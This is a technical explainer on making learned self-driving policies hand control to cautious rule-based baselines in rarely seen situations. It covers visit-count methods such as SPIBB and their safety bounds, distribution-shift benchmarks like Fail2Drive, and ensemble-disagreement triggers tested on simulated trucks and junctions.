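# Falling back to cautious baseline policies in rarely seen driving situations

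## Why learned driving policies fail in situations they have rarely seen

A driving policy is a rule that takes what an automated vehicle observes at one moment and returns an action, usually a steering angle and an acceleration, or a short path to follow. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, but developers now increasingly use large neural networks fitted to data. These learned policies drive smoothly in ordinary traffic but are less dependable in situations that the data barely covered. One remedy is to keep a simpler baseline policy, whose behaviour engineers understand well, and give it control whenever the vehicle is in a situation that was rare in training.

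### Learned policies and baselines

According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), training usually has two stages. In the first, imitation learning, developers adjust the network until it outputs the actions that human drivers took in recordings. In the second, reinforcement learning, the policy drives by trial and error, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and a penalty for bad ones such as collisions. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a Q-value, the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given situation and then continuing to drive. The simplest policy based on Q-values takes the action with the highest Q-value.

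A driving policy works from an observation, such as a set of camera images or a list of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The observation never includes the full situation, and a pedestrian behind a parked van may be missing from both the images and the list. The visit count of an observation is the number of times it occurred in the training data. One can also count how often it occurred together with a particular action. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a count has to include similar observations as well as exact repeats.

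A common baseline is the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. It sets only the acceleration, from the car's speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The formula's constants are the desired speed v₀, the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b, a standstill distance s₀ and a time headway T. The formula uses them to calculate a desired gap s*. With s₀ at 2 metres and T at 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 24.5 metres for a car travelling at 15 metres per second behind another at the same speed. The car brakes harder as the real gap shrinks below that. Anyone can work out from the formula what the car will do, but the formula has no term for steering or for a blocked lane.

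A trajectory-sampling planner generates a set of candidate paths and speeds, simulates each one a few seconds ahead, discards those that end in a collision or off the road, and follows the best of the rest. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind, built to teach a learned policy. When the normal plan leads to a predicted collision that braking alone may not prevent, the planner shifts the path sideways in small steps, and inside junctions it also tries slowing to a half or a quarter of the current speed. Among the candidates that stay in permitted lanes and hit nothing, it prefers the fastest, then the one with the smallest shift. If no candidate qualifies, the car keeps to its original path and brakes fully. The simulation assumes that other road users do not react to the car. This is often false, but engineers can state the limitation in advance.

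### An action for every input

A neural network computes an action from any observation in the right format. Training adjusts this computation so that the action is right for the observations in the training data. The network applies the same computation to every other observation, but training has not checked whether the resulting action is right. The output, such as a steering angle of three degrees, does not show whether the training data contained thousands of similar examples or none.

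Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by the robotaxi company Waymo, that rare situations can cause an imitation policy "to respond unpredictably". They trained an imitation policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and tested it in simulation on ten-second segments. It collided or left the road in 4.35% of all test segments and in 9.74% of the hardest 1%. For a policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, the failure rate rose far less, from 3.35% to 3.72%. The researchers used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, which is hard to measure directly, so some of the increase in failures may come from segments that would be hard however often they occurred in the data.

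Reinforcement learning has a problem of its own because it chooses the action with the highest estimate, which may be high only by chance. Suppose a car has eleven available actions. One succeeds 80% of the time, and the data contain enough trials of it to make the estimate accurate. The other ten each succeed 30% of the time, and the data contain only three trials of each. Each of these ten has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of succeeding in all three trials, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.973¹⁰, or about 24%. When that happens, the policy rejects the action that succeeds 80% of the time for one that appears to succeed 100% of the time but really succeeds 30% of the time.

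Averaged over all outcomes, the policy succeeds about 68% of the time, when it could have succeeded 80% of the time. With thirty poor actions instead of ten, the chance that at least one looks perfect rises to 56%. More trials reduce the risk quickly. If each of the ten actions had ten trials, the chance that any of them would show a success rate above 80% would be roughly one in 700. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates are too high, and the largest errors occur where there are the fewest data. A policy that keeps learning from new trials will try the overestimated action again, and the failures will lower its estimate. A policy trained on a fixed set of recordings gets no such correction. Lu and colleagues mention a family of methods that add an imitation term to Q-learning, partly to stop it overestimating actions outside the data. A minimum visit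 count would also have prevented the error in this example by excluding the ten poorly measured actions.

### Thin data, random traffic and the truly new

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The good action fails one time in five because traffic is partly random, and more trials would not change that. Another driver sometimes accelerates when most would yield. The uncertainty about the poor actions is called epistemic and comes from having too little data. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in three trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, while 800 successes in 1,000 trials narrow the range to about 77–82%. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the learned policy in particular, since a baseline policy faces the same unpredictable drivers. Researchers often estimate it by training a group of networks separately on the same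 task, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their outputs differ.

Data on a situation can be scarce because the situation is rare in the traffic being recorded, or because it is out-of-distribution, meaning that the source of the data never produces it. A motorcycle overtaking on the wrong side is rare. It might appear five times in a large set of recordings, and ten times as much recording would yield about fifty examples. A road blocked from kerb to kerb is out-of-distribution for a policy trained in a simulator whose scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can drive around. No amount of further data from those scenarios would include it. A count of how often each situation appears in the training data would be low in both cases, but collecting more of the same data helps only when the situation is rare.

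When a benchmark's test scenes lie close to its training scenes, a high score partly reflects memory of those places and can hide weaker performance elsewhere. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined the first version of NAVSIM, a standard test built from recorded drives, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. When the training and test areas were separated geographically, performance dropped mainly at places that a drive in the original training set had passed. Models even predicted road geometry that was not visible in any camera image.

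### How small errors leave the data behind

A car can also reach unfamiliar situations without anything unusual happening around it. Imitation data come from human drivers, who mostly stay near the middle of the lane. When a learned policy makes a slight steering error, the car ends up where human drivers seldom were. The policy is less accurate there, so its next error is larger. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a policy errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's own path, its total error over T steps can grow as εT², because one early mistake can spoil every step after it. If the errors were independent, the total would grow only as εT.

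Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured the effect on ordinary turns at junctions. When one model started from positions a human driver had occupied, its plans strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of frames. When it drove on from positions it had reached by itself, they did so on 12%. The researchers also tested three models on turns they normally completed, but with the car rotated by 4° at the junction entry. Depending on the model, between a fifth and a third of the turns failed when the rotation was towards that model's weaker side. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. The models also drift on straight roads, but most of them steer back.

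This is why a policy can do well on recorded data but badly in a closed-loop test, where its actions determine what it meets next. Four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested produced good plans for 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. In closed-loop simulation, the same four completed only 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient.

The standard remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, in which the learned policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for the states it gets into, and the policy trains on those examples as well. Zhong and colleagues applied a version of it to SimLingo, a driving model that works from a single camera. They had found that near-collisions were far more common when SimLingo drove than in its training data, so it had little chance to learn how to avoid them or recover. The extra training raised its success rate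 on unfamiliar scenarios from 55% to 66% and left its rate on familiar ones almost unchanged, at 80%.

### Fail2Drive

Those unfamiliar scenarios come from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026), which tests driving models outside their training distribution. *Fail2Drive* has 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. One route in each pair uses a kind of situation that CARLA-trained models have been trained on. The other keeps the same location, traffic and destination but makes one change, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal, removing a construction site's warning sign, or blocking the whole road with trucks. Because everything else stays fixed, the difference in score measures the effect of the change. The changed routes cover 17 classes of scenario.

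Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each and reported two scores, the success rate and the driving score. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the success rate as the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. The driving score gives partial credit, multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction.

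| Model | Input | Driving score, familiar → shifted | Success rate, familiar → shifted | Relative fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1% → 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3% → 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0% → 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7% → 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3% → 55.0% | 30.6% |
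| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5% → 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0% → 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average relative fall in success rate is 22.8%. Stronger models have since appeared, but their success rates also fall. *AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists BridgeDrive at 95.0% on familiar routes and 75.0% on shifted ones, and TFv6 at 93.3% and 70.7%.

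PlanT 2.0 has the largest fall in the table, even though it receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor perception cannot explain its result. At one construction site, its score fell from perfect to zero when the traffic cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, not for obstructed lanes in general. A rule-based driver with the same privileged information declined only from 97.0% to 95.3%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle these scenarios. Its result therefore shows that the routes are solvable, but is little evidence of how an ordinary baseline would cope.

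The four strongest models did worst where the right response was one their training seldom demonstrated, such as stopping and waiting. When a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road, all four went from near-perfect scores to zero. They generally kept following the lane. The printed wall is also a difficult case for a scheme based on visit counts. A picture of an open road looks to a camera like one of the most frequently visited observations, so a count based on images alone might never flag it.

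### Trigger, fallback and return

Any system that hands control to a baseline must determine when to switch, what to switch to, and when to switch back. The test for when to switch, called the trigger, can use visit counts, disagreement within an ensemble, or the learned policy's plan itself. A badly chosen trigger can do harm. Liu and colleagues tried a monitor that slowed the car whenever a learned planner's scores for its candidate paths were close together or spread out. On Fail2Drive's shifted routes, the planner succeeded 52.5% of the time without the monitor and 32.5% with it.

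When a fallback takes over, its range of manoeuvres matters as much as its caution. In another of their experiments, a set of rules vetoed the same planner's unsafe paths and could replace them only with a conservative response. Collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate, averaged over familiar and shifted routes, also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. Better object detection raised success to 74.0% and reduced collisions to 0.050. When the researchers also let the system creep, reverse or drive around an obstacle, success rose to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145.

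A system with a fallback policy must also decide when to return control to the learned policy. If the same threshold governs both switches, a car close to it can flip rapidly between policies. And if the fallback has stopped the car halfway across a junction, the learned policy must resume from a position where few drivers in the data ever stopped. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets specialised driving routines take over parts of the control from a learned model and sets conditions for returning it. The system checks that the manoeuvre is complete and that the model is ready to continue from the car's present state. After a merge or a crossing, the model then drives on trial, and the routine can retake control until the car is moving or has a good reason to wait. In a single run of each version on 62 simulated routes, the full system succeeded on 60 and hit no vehicles,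 while the version without the readiness check and the trial succeeded on 55 and had four collisions with other vehicles.

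## Copying the baseline wherever the data hold too few visits

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) built SPIBB, an algorithm based on a minimum visit count. It takes a fixed set of recordings and the baseline policy that produced them, and returns a new policy. They proved that, with high probability, the new policy performs at least nearly as well as the baseline.

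The theory assumes a finite list of states and actions, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and puts every pair with fewer than N visits into a "bootstrapped set". It also builds a model of the environment from the recorded frequencies, then searches for the policy that earns the most reward in that model. For every pair in the bootstrapped set, the new policy must choose the action with exactly the same probability as the baseline.

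The constraint is applied before anyone uses the policy. It produces a single policy that matches the baseline where data are scarce, so a vehicle running it would need no separate trigger to switch to the baseline. The constraint also applies to each action separately, so within one state the policy can copy the baseline on a rare action and depart from it on common ones.

### A choice between three actions

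Suppose a car comes up behind a slow tractor. The baseline follows it with probability 0.5, drops further back with probability 0.3 and overtakes with probability 0.2. The data contain 400 examples each of following and dropping back but only four of overtaking. The threshold N is 10. The estimated values are 0.6 for following and 0.4 for dropping back. The table gives the new probabilities of following, dropping back and overtaking, in that order.

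| Estimated value of overtaking | No constraint | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.9) | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.8 / 0 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0 / 0.2 |
| Low (0.1) | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 / 0.2 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

Without a constraint, the car would overtake every time based on four trials. Strict SPIBB keeps the probability of overtaking at 0.2, whatever its estimated value, and gives the other 0.8 to the better of the two well-measured actions. Relaxed SPIBB treats the baseline's 0.2 as a maximum, so it behaves like the strict variant when overtaking looks good and stops overtaking when it looks bad.

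When the few available trials of overtaking went badly, the relaxed variant seems more sensible than the strict one, which still overtakes one time in five. But four trials can also make a good action look bad. If the baseline's rare action is an emergency swerve that usually prevents a crash, a few unlucky recordings would make the relaxed variant drop it. The safety theorem therefore covers only the strict variant, although the relaxed one did better in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

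### The safety theorem

Let π be the policy that strict SPIBB returns and π_b the baseline. Write ρ(π, M*) for the total reward that π earns on average in the true environment M*, and ρ(π, M̂) for the same quantity in the model M̂ estimated from the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ, where

ζ = (4·Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √[(2/N) · ln(2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ)] − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

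Here ζ is the allowed loss, δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, N the visit threshold, |X| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay. Vmax is an upper limit on the absolute value of the total discounted reward. The term with the square root measures statistical error. The bracket at the end is the improvement the model predicts, which offsets part of that error.

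The proof first shows that after N visits to a pair, the recorded frequencies of the next states lie within a distance ε of the true probabilities, where ε is the square root in the formula. The factor 2^|X| appears because the proof has to cover every subset of next states. These errors add up along a drive, so the value of any permitted policy in the model differs from its true value by at most 2εVmax/(1 − γ). Finally, this bound doubles because the comparison involves two policies, the new one and the baseline.

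### A hundred million visits per pair

Suppose a small problem has 100 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum value of 1 and a 5% failure probability. The logarithm is then 79.2, of which 69.3 comes from the factor 2^100, and the multiplier in front of the root is 80. Reducing the error term to 0.1 requires an N of about 101 million. The data would need at least 50 billion recorded steps before the policy could depart from the baseline on all 500 state-action pairs.

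Halving the error term quadruples the required N, but lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% raises N only to about 106 million. A longer horizon has a much larger effect. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 20 steps, or two seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second. A ten-second horizon needs a factor of 0.99, which multiplies N by 25 even if the maximum value stays at 1. Below about 250,000 visits, the error term in the original example exceeds 2. Values between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the error term alone then doesn't rule out any possible difference.

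Later theory has reduced the number of visits required. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) quotes a bound without the factor 2^|X|. The printed formula omits the square on the loss; with the square included, the example needs about 22 million visits per pair. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on SPIBB, still describes the data needed for a guarantee on every pair as substantial.

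Engelen and colleagues also pool counts across pairs that follow the same probabilities. If 50 pairs share one chance of slipping on ice and each has four visits, the pooled count is 200. In a grid world and a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100. But the engineer has to know in advance which pairs share probabilities, and one wrong estimate then affects all of them. Some runs fell below the baseline, more severely than with ordinary SPIBB. The losses stayed within the theoretical limit, but this was a weak test because, at a threshold of 200, the limit was about 41 points in a 20-round game and 2,895 points in a taxi simulation.

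A separate technique in the same work needs no data. It removes an action if the best outcome that action could lead to is worse than the outcome the car can guarantee by choosing well. This also saved up to a factor of 100, though only in two of the five test environments.

### Experiments with thresholds of 5 to 20

Laroche and colleagues used thresholds millions of times smaller than the theorem requires. Their simplest test was a grid of 25 squares with four moves, and each move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers repeated the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and looked at the worst 1% of results as well as the average.

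Reinforcement learning without a constraint improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies. This happened even with very large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. Relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The strict variant fell slightly below it when the threshold was low and the data held only ten trajectories (complete trips from start to goal). At N = 20 both variants were safe, and with large datasets they came close to the best possible score.

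The theorem's guarantee is too weak to explain this success. For the same grid at N = 20, with a maximum value of 1 and a 5% failure probability, its error term is about 128, although a policy can fall at most 0.4 below the baseline. The term is so large because a worst-case proof must cover every estimate being wrong in the most harmful way at once, which seldom happens. The evidence for small thresholds therefore comes from experiments, and a threshold that works in one task may fail in another. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tuned SPIBB for performance on two benchmarks and arrived at thresholds of 10 and 7. They also tested the guarantees and found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

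How much SPIBB helps also depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was barely better than random choice, unconstrained learning beat SPIBB on small datasets and was also safe, because almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB variants avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. A competent driving planner is closer to the near-optimal baseline than to the near-random one.

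The largest test was a simulated helicopter with nine thrust settings. Because the helicopter's position and speed vary continuously, the researchers used a pseudo-count, in which each recorded state with the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the count, depending on how near it is to the state being counted. A neural network estimated the Q-values, and it did much worse than the baseline without the constraint. Adding the constraint improved average performance at thresholds of 1 or more, and improved the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

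The theorem does not extend to this network. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe that existing guarantees mostly concern fixed datasets and small, countable state spaces. They prove related results for networks that learn a model of their environment while acting in it, provided each update stays close to the current policy. Their method matched or exceeded standard algorithms on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. But the current policy changes with every update, so the method does not preserve a fixed, cautious baseline to return to.

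### A budget for departures from the baseline

A hard threshold doesn't account for how far a pair's visit count is above or below it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with an error budget for each state. The size of each change in an action's probability is multiplied by the action's uncertainty, which shrinks with the square root of its visit count. The sum of these products in a state must not exceed the state's budget.

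In the tractor example, leaving out a constant factor, the uncertainty is 1/√400 = 0.05 for following and for dropping back, and 1/√4 = 0.5 for overtaking. Moving all 0.3 of the probability from dropping back to following uses 0.3 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.03 of the budget. Moving just 0.1 from dropping back to overtaking uses 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.055. A budget of 0.055 would permit either change, so the car could overtake slightly more often than the baseline does, which both variants of SPIBB forbid.

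In tests on random environments and the helicopter, the soft version did better than SPIBB both on average and in its worst runs. Nadjahi and colleagues also presented it as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relies on a false assumption. The assumption is that uncertainty grows on average by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, or about 1.05 when the discount factor γ is 0.95. If one state leads to two others with equal probability, each receives about half the visits, and uncertainty grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In the random environments from the original experiments, Scholl and colleagues found no case that satisfied the assumption with a discount factor above 0.6.

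Branching of this kind is normal in traffic, where one manoeuvre can draw many different responses. Scholl and colleagues restored the guarantee by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the returns the baseline actually earned. However, the variant that performed best in their tests has no guarantee.

### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

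SPIBB needs to know how likely the baseline is to take each action. When people collected the data, there is no formula for their policy, so these probabilities have to be estimated. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimated them from the recordings. If drivers overtook in 20 of 100 visits to a state, the estimated probability of overtaking there is 0.2. In a state with no visits, every action receives the same probability.

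The estimate adds another term to the allowed loss. This term shrinks as the number of independent trajectories grows, so a few very long recordings do little to reduce it. With rewards capped at 0.05 per step to keep the total within 1, the problem with 100 states and 5 actions requires about 300,000 trajectories to keep the term to 0.1, allowing a further 5% probability of failure. A large fleet could record that many trips, so this requirement is mild compared with the number of visits the main theorem requires.

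The researchers tested the method on the helicopter task with 1,000 datasets of each size. They used a neural network to imitate the baseline and set the threshold at only 1 for the smaller datasets and 3 for the larger ones. Each table cell gives the average score and the share of runs that beat the true baseline's average of 2.27.

| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
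| Imitation of the baseline alone | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3.2%) |
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 2.85 (92.8%) | 3.34 (99.2%) |
| SPIBB with the imitation | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
| Soft version with the true baseline | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft version with the imitation | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Q-learning without a constraint | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (7.6%) |

An imperfect copy of the baseline was far better than no baseline, but the copy's quality mattered most when data were scarce. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB beat the true baseline in 93% of runs when it had the baseline's real probabilities, but in only 58% when it had the copy.

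### Counting observations and memories

The theorem relies on counts of visits to true states, but a car has only observations. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends SPIBB to such partially observable problems. Its policies have a limited memory, for example of the last two observations, and visits are counted for each combination of memory, current observation and action. The guarantee still holds if remembering more would never change the predictions about future observations and rewards.

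In the new bound, the exponent in 2^|X| becomes the number of possible observations, which can be much smaller than the number of states. A longer memory describes each situation better, but the number of combinations grows quickly, leaving fewer examples of each. With 20 possible observations and a memory of up to two earlier ones, there are 21² × 20 = 8,820 situations and, with five actions, 44,100 pairs to count. Under the same settings as before, each pair needs about 36 million visits instead of 101 million, but there are 88 times as many pairs.

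Simão, Suilen and Jansen tested the method on three small problems. In a maze where remembering two observations is nearly sufficient, SPIBB reliably improved on the baseline even at a threshold of 5, apart from a drop in the worst 1% of runs. In another problem, a voicemail system must guess from noisy answers whether a user wants to keep a message. When the policy could use only the current observation, SPIBB did worse than the baseline, and raising the threshold from 5 to 50 did not fix this. The baseline chose partly at random, which made up for some of its missing memory. Once the counts passed the threshold, SPIBB replaced this mixture with one fixed action per observation. When the policy could also remember one more observation, SPIBB reliably improved on the baseline at a threshold of 50.

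High counts therefore don't prove safety when the observation leaves out something important, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. More recordings of the same view would raise the count without revealing the pedestrian, but remembering that someone walked behind the van two seconds earlier would help.

### Human recordings and a rule-based planner

A developer who wanted to use SPIBB in a car would probably have recordings of human drivers, with a rule-based planner as the baseline. The theorem does not cover this combination, because it assumes that the baseline collected the data. The proof treats each released action and the baseline driving that follows it, up to the next free choice, as one long action, so every recorded visit counts as a trial of the whole stretch. If humans drove that stretch, the recordings contain no trial of the planner's driving there.

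On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, human drivers often enter while another car is approaching, then settle who goes first by pulling into a gap or reversing a little. Entering has a high visit count and usually ends well, so SPIBB may choose it. The situations halfway down the street vary so much that each has a low count, so there the policy copies the baseline planner. A planner that can only brake would stop nose to nose with the oncoming car. This can happen even though every count is correct, because the good outcomes in the data depended on what the human drivers did after entering.

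A rule-based planner also differs from the baselines in these experiments in that it normally picks one action with certainty. Suppose it always waits behind a double-parked van, while human drivers almost always go round. Waiting then has too few visits in the data, so strict SPIBB must keep its probability at 1, even if the data contain thousands of successful passes. Relaxed SPIBB could choose to go round, but it has no guarantee. If the planner had collected the data itself, the recordings would contain only its own choice in each state. Every alternative would have a count of zero, so SPIBB would reproduce the planner exactly. To learn anything better, the planner would have to try other actions at random, which is easier to justify in simulation than on a public road.

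Using an estimate of the human drivers' policy as the baseline would fit the theorem's assumptions more closely, but the guarantee would then be relative to the average recorded driver, and the fallback would itself be a learned policy. In a state with no visits, the counting estimate would choose among the available actions at random, and a neural network trained to imitate the drivers would be unreliable, which is the problem the baseline was meant to solve. The developer would lose the planner's predictable behaviour in the rarely seen situations where it was needed.

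Both arrangements can also go wrong when the recordings omit something drivers responded to. Simão, Suilen and Jansen assume that whoever collected the data acted only on what was recorded, but human drivers also respond to eye contact, gestures and sirens. If they drive past a waiting pedestrian only after a wave, and the recordings omit the wave, driving past will wrongly look safe even without one, despite the high visit count.

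Other road users may also change their behaviour in response to the new policy. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies the SPIBB rule to games with several players, holding the other players' strategies fixed while one player improves. It states that the fallback guarantees performance no worse than the baseline, a stronger claim than the original theorem, which allows a loss of up to ζ. Applying this method to traffic also requires assuming that other road users' strategies stay fixed. If drivers learn that an automated car always yields, recordings from before it arrived no longer show how they will treat it.

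Part of the method still works with human data. If the observation contains everything relevant, traffic responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, so one-step estimates for well-recorded actions remain valid. The policy also still cannot prefer a rarely recorded action merely because its estimate is high. Laroche and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind by collecting the grid-world data with random moves while keeping the original baseline. Both variants still clearly outperformed the competing methods, and were completely safe except when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories. However, random moves cover a small grid fairly evenly, while human drivers concentrate on a few sensible actions and leave few examples of the states in which a planner would have to take over.

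## Braking or giving way when an ensemble of networks disagrees

When situations almost never repeat exactly, disagreement among an ensemble's Q-values can be used instead of a low visit count to identify unfamiliar ones. Carl-Johan Hoel and colleagues tested this idea in simulated traffic in two early studies. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained a policy to drive a truck on a highway. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained one to drive a car through intersections.

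### Ten networks, each with a fixed random part

Separately trained networks do not always disagree where data are missing. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an environment in which no action has earned a reward so far. Every network may then learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations that the data never covered. Their remedy gives each member of the ensemble a second network:

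Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β · p_k(s, a)

Here k numbers the ensemble members, s is the situation and a is the action. Training adjusts the network f_k. The prior function p_k is a second network that keeps its random initial settings, and β sets its weight.

Suppose the true value of an action is 50, and the fixed parts of three members contribute 3, −2 and 5. With enough data, training moves their trained parts to 47, 52 and 45, so each sum is 50. In an unfamiliar situation, the fixed parts might contribute −4, 6 and 1. Training has not offset these numbers, so if the trained parts still contribute the same amounts, the sums are 43, 58 and 46.

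Both of Hoel's studies used ten members. Each new piece of experience had a 50% chance of entering each member's data, so a rare event reached about five of the ten. The trigger was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the members' Q-values divided by their mean. In the example, it is zero in the familiar situation and 6.5/49, or about 0.13, in the unfamiliar one.

At each decision, the rule bars every action whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The vehicle takes the remaining action with the highest mean Q-value, and if none remains, it uses a fixed fallback. The rule treats each action separately, as SPIBB does, so the vehicle does not have to stop just because one action is uncertain. However, the rule lacks a theorem like SPIBB's that compares the result with a baseline.

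### A truck on a simulated highway

The truck drove among 25 cars on a one-way road with three lanes. Once a second, the policy chose one of ten actions. Nine combined a lane choice with an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 m/s², and the tenth was hard braking at 4 m/s². The fallback was to brake equally hard and stay in the lane. After about four million training steps, the ratio for the chosen actions settled near 0.01 with little spread, and Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02.

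Later tests compared the ensemble with a standard single-network policy in situations absent from training. In one test, a vehicle stood still in the truck's lane, and slower traffic in the next lane prevented a lane change. In training, all other vehicles had travelled at 15 to 35 m/s. The truck approached at 25 m/s and could detect the obstacle from 200 metres. From that speed, it needs 78 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², but 313 metres at 1 m/s². The standard policy braked too late and crashed.

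The ensemble's mean Q-values also favoured keeping the speed while the obstacle was far away, which would have caused a collision. But the ratio rose above 0.02 as soon as the obstacle came within range, and the fallback stopped the truck in time. The truck needed only 78 of the 200 metres available to stop, so the fallback could have triggered almost five seconds later and still prevented the crash.

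In another test, a slow vehicle blocked the truck's lane while a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. Under the standard policy, the truck moved over to overtake, and the car could not brake fast enough to avoid hitting it. The ensemble also rated the lane change highest, but with a ratio above 0.025, which was too high for the action to be allowed. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a ratio of about 0.015, so the truck did that and changed lanes once the car had passed. The fallback was not needed because barring the lane change was enough.

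When a policy trained on a one-way road first met oncoming traffic, the ratios rose above 0.2, ten times the threshold of 0.02. The threshold had to be set much more precisely for the speeding car, since 0.03 might have allowed the lane change and 0.01 would have barred gentle braking as well. These tests also used chosen situations, so they show that the trigger can work, but not how often it would catch unfamiliar situations on a highway.

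### Giving way at a junction

In the junction study, the car approached at 10 m/s and met one to four crossing vehicles, most of which would not stop for it. Four times a second, the policy chose between taking the right of way, giving way and following one of the other vehicles through. The ratio averaged 0.04 in normal driving and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of decisions, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2. The fallback was to give way, with the braking limit raised from 5 to 10 m/s², about the maximum for a car on dry asphalt.

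Without the trigger, the trained ensemble still collided occasionally in 100 test episodes that resembled its training. Before one collision, the ratio rose sharply, but the car braked too late to avoid a vehicle in the junction. With the trigger active, the ensemble had no collisions, though zero in 100 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result shows that the trigger can also detect rare situations inside the training distribution. According to the researchers, this works because such situations seldom update the networks, so training never offsets their random parts.

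In the tests outside the training distribution, all crossing vehicles drove at the same speed, which was raised in steps to 20 m/s. Training speeds had ranged from 8 to 12 m/s. The trigger prevented most collisions, and the fallback took over in more episodes as the speed rose.

A car that stays out of the junction cannot collide in it, so collision counts alone favour a trigger that fires too often. The junction study did not report how many episodes ran out of time. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) reported this for a truck at a similar junction. The surrounding cars drove at up to 15 m/s in training and up to 25 m/s in the test. A strict threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within 100 seconds.

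### What a false alarm costs

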